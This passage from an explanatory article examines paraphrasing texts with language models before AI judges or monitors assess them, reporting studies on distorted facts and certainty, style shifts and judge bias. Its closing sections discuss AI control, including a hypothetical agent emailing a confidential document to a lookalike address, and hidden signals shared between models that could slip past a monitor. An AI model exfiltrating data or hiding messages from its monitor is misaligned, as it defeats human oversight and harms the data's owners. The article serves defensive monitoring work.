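Standardizing did not reliably make individual decisions more stable. GPT-4o-mini's decisions on two versions of the same complaint differed by an average of 0.147 tiers before standardizing and 0.138 after. For Jev, the figures were 0.084 and 0.085. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. Priest attributes this to the standardizing rewrite being another paraphrase, with incidental wording of its own. Averaging over three styles reduced the differences by 18% to 19%, but any average of three decisions varies less than a single one. For GPT-4o-mini, a majority vote over the three styles lowered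 the chance that two versions received different monetary decisions only slightly, from 4.1% to 3.6%.

### How many complaints changed in substance

Two models from outside the tested systems, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, audited a sample of the rewrites. They listed every difference in amounts, dates, responsibility, certainty and other facts, and marked as material those that could reasonably change the remedy. The often-quoted figures, 3.3% of rewrites flagged by Opus and 11.7% by GPT-5.2, are for rewrites that imitated the 36 kinds of writer. At least one auditor flagged a material change in 13.2% of these imitations, and both did in 1.8%. For the standardizing rewrites, which are the ones that matter for hiding authorship, the rates were 6.5% and 0.2%. They were probably lower because plain English gives a rewriter less reason to embellish than playing a character does.

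The sample included only 150 standardized texts, and the 95% interval around the 6.5% runs from 2.4% to 11.1%. The auditors also agreed poorly on the imitations. They gave the same verdict on 84.5% of them, but both left most texts unflagged, so they would have agreed on about 81.5% by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

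κ ≈ (0.845 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815) ≈ 0.16.

A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Both auditors caught at least 98% of the deliberate factual changes, so they are reliable at catching large errors. The error rate for small ones depends heavily on which model checks them.

### From complainants to models

Priest wanted to hide the style of people, or more exactly of models imitating how groups of people write. The 94% and 87% therefore don't predict self-preference. Shared belief limits what rewriting can do for judges, but it doesn't arise in a system that decides complaints, because that system has no complaint of its own to agree with.

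The procedure is the same, and so are some of its problems. A judge's average preference for its own model family resembles a gap between groups. Priest's result suggests that a standard style can shrink such a gap while verdicts on single answers still depend on incidental wording. Given what happened with Jev, an operator also has to test the rewriter with the particular judge. GPT-4o-mini judged text in its own prose and Jev judged text in another model's, which may have contributed to the difference, but two systems are too few to tell.

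Standardizing removed more traces of the writer from grammar than from vocabulary. The kind of writer being imitated explained 55% of the variation in grammar among versions of a complaint before standardizing and 4% afterwards. For vocabulary, the share fell from 72% to 32%. Vocabulary also survived rewriting best when Modarres and colleagues tried to identify models.

### Errors in certainty and reasoning

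Rewriters change certainty far more often than they change facts. Belem and colleagues had five models paraphrase single sentences, then asked GPT-5.4 mini which version sounded more certain, comparing each pair twice with the order swapped. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases of scientific findings differed from the source in certainty. For sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they expressed uncertainty, the range was 24% to 38%. Most of the models raised certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. In one case, a radiologist had listed a lung disease as a possible explanation, and Qwen3 8B's paraphrase stated it as the explanation.

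Larger models were not consistently better at preserving certainty. GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 19% of the radiology sentences and Claude Opus 4.7 changed 27%. GPT-5.4 mini changed the fewest, 11%, but it was also the judge. A different kind of classifier ranked the three GPT models in the same order, which makes it less likely that GPT-5.4 mini did best because it favored its own rewrites. In whole documents, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in academic abstracts but only 2% to 5% of the sentences in radiology reports. Belem and colleagues have not validated the document-level measure as thoroughly as the sentence-level one.

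Telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty only reduced the share of altered scientific paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty then roughly balanced, so the average was about right, but many individual sentences were still wrong. The distortion was worse when the models always chose the most probable next word, a common setting when operators want repeatable results. Repeated paraphrasing can hide an author better, but it can also increase the distortion. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one pass and 40% after five.

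Even light editing can damage a text's reasoning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave models student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages, but still concluded that the country was not ready and dropped the "perhaps". The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay, which may have led them to change more than they were asked to.

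An operator can ask the rewriter to preserve reasoning more carefully. In one set of instructions, Anwar and colleagues told their rewriter to keep every step, including dead ends, in the original order and at about the original length. This protects the argument, but it also preserves any clues to the author, or hidden signals, in the order and length of the steps.

### The rewriter's style, and who gains from it

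Rewriting replaces the author's style. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal stories. All three changed 13 measures of style in the same direction, towards longer words, more varied vocabulary and fewer uses of "I". Words such as "because" also became rarer as the models compressed explicit reasoning into abstract statements. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the shift by only 32%. These results are compatible with earlier evidence suggesting that a rewriter leaves few marks of its own. If most models push text towards the same polished style, that style can show that a model revised the text but not which model. People wrote these stories, and text originally written by a model may change less.

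This new style can decide a comparison when only one of the texts has it. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had six models review the confident and hesitant versions of each paper separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the hesitant version higher for 6%. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 20% and 8%, and the other four models also favoured the confident versions. Sonnet would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hesitant version.

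Hedges affected scores more than emphatic words did. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three reviewers in that test, while removing emphatic words clearly changed only Sonnet's scores. Compared with the unedited papers, the hesitant versions scored lower with all six reviewers, but the confident versions scored clearly higher with only two. A rewriter that adds doubt to one answer is therefore a greater danger than one that makes it sound more confident. This makes it more plausible that judge paraphrasing harmed the competitor by adding doubt to its answer.

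Polishing can still raise a text's score. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers gave human-written papers an average score of 5.69, which rose to 5.94 after a model polished 40% of the text. A benchmark that rewrote only the human answers, or only those of one model family, could similarly raise their scores and shift the ranking.

Rewriting both answers with the same model is fairer, but it may still affect them differently. In Belem and colleagues' study, four of five models made 50% to 75% of the tentative scientific findings sound more certain and 20% to 50% of the confident ones sound less certain. Suppose B states flatly that the character leaves because he is ashamed, and C says he probably leaves to find his brother. After rewriting, both may sound equally sure. This would help C if the judge likes confidence, but it would hide C's caution from a judge meant to reward caution when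 it is justified.

### When the wording is what counts

Some texts can't be rewritten before judging because the judge has to assess the wording itself. A poem loses its rhythm and line breaks when it is paraphrased. When the task is to explain something clearly, a rewriter that makes every answer clear removes the difference between good and bad explanations. Persuasive writing has the same problem because its force depends partly on emphasis and the order of its points. For such tasks, using an outside judge is better than rewriting.

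Other texts must stay exact. A single extra space in a delete command can change which files it removes, and a quotation is false if its words change. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured the damage from models' edits to 52 kinds of document, including ledgers, recipes and sheet music. A model made an edit and then tried to reverse it in a new session, so a perfect model would have restored the original. The three best models scored between 94.2% and 96.8% after one such round trip, and between 71.5% and 80.9% after ten. These edits were harder than paraphrasing, and the models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better. Generic measures of similarity, including a grade from GPT-5.4, explained at most 25% of the variation in the researchers' purpose-built scores, so an operator could easily overlook the damage.

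Python was the exception, where 17 of the 19 models finished with almost no loss. Operators can also normalize code with a fixed script instead of a model, as Barkhordar and Thapa did. But a script that deletes comments and renames variables makes the code useless for judging readability.

When a text mixes prose with commands, quotations or figures, the operator can replace those passages with numbered placeholders, have the model rewrite only the prose, and then restore the original passages. This prevents rewriting errors in them, but it also preserves any hidden signal they contain.

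### What a monitor loses

A rewriter may remove the signs that a monitor uses to detect a problem. Suppose an agent emails a confidential document to an address that imitates a colleague's, with the digit 1 in place of a letter l. The rewriter could change the 1 to an l as if correcting a typing error, and the monitor would then see what looks like an ordinary email to a colleague.

Tone can also be evidence. Priest's standardized complaints were more formal and less emotional than the originals, and he points out that distress can show that a customer is vulnerable. He recommends using the standardized text only for the automated decision and keeping the original for the record and for human review.

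A monitor that reads only a rewrite also can't quote what the agent wrote. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) required monitors to back each report with a passage from the original or a step number, and kept only reports whose quoted evidence matched the original exactly. If the rewriter keeps the steps in order, the monitor can give a step number instead of a quote, and a program can fetch that step of the original for a person to read.

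Showing the monitor both versions in one prompt would restore the lost details, but also any hidden message. If the monitor reads each version in a separate prompt, the operator can hold back an action when the monitor flags either one. If the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions in the originals and 15% in the rewrites, and the misses are independent, it misses only 1.5% in both. False-alarm rates of 2% and 3% would add up to about 5%. In practice, one model's mistakes on two versions of the same text are far from independent, so the gain would be smaller. A different trusted model could read the originals instead. The two monitors would then be less likely to make the same mistakes, and the one reading the originals would be less likely to share a code with the model that wrote them.

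### Cost and delay

Rewriting short texts takes few tokens. Priest's standardizing step used about 390 input tokens and 220 output tokens per complaint, roughly as many as the decision itself, and using three styles tripled the token use. In the story example, rewriting would add proportionally less, because the judge has to read a passage of about 4,200 words once for each order of the answers, while the rewriter handles only a sentence or two.

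Rewriting a long transcript can be slow because the rewriter has to write the whole text again, while the monitor replies with only a few words. A 100-kilobyte transcript is about 25,000 tokens, so one rewrite would take about four minutes at an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second. That delay hardly matters for grading a benchmark overnight, but it does if an agent must wait for approval before each action. Splitting the transcript and rewriting the parts at the same time would shorten the wait, but a rewriter that sees only one part may not know what "the file" or "she" refers to.

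Checking rewrites adds to their cost. If an automatic test rejects a share r of rewrites and the model tries again after each rejection, the average number of attempts is 1/(1 − r), or about 1.1 when the test rejects one in ten. An outside auditor costs more because it has to read both versions in full and list the differences. An operator with many texts would probably audit a sample, as Priest did, and run the cheap checks on numbers and names for every text.
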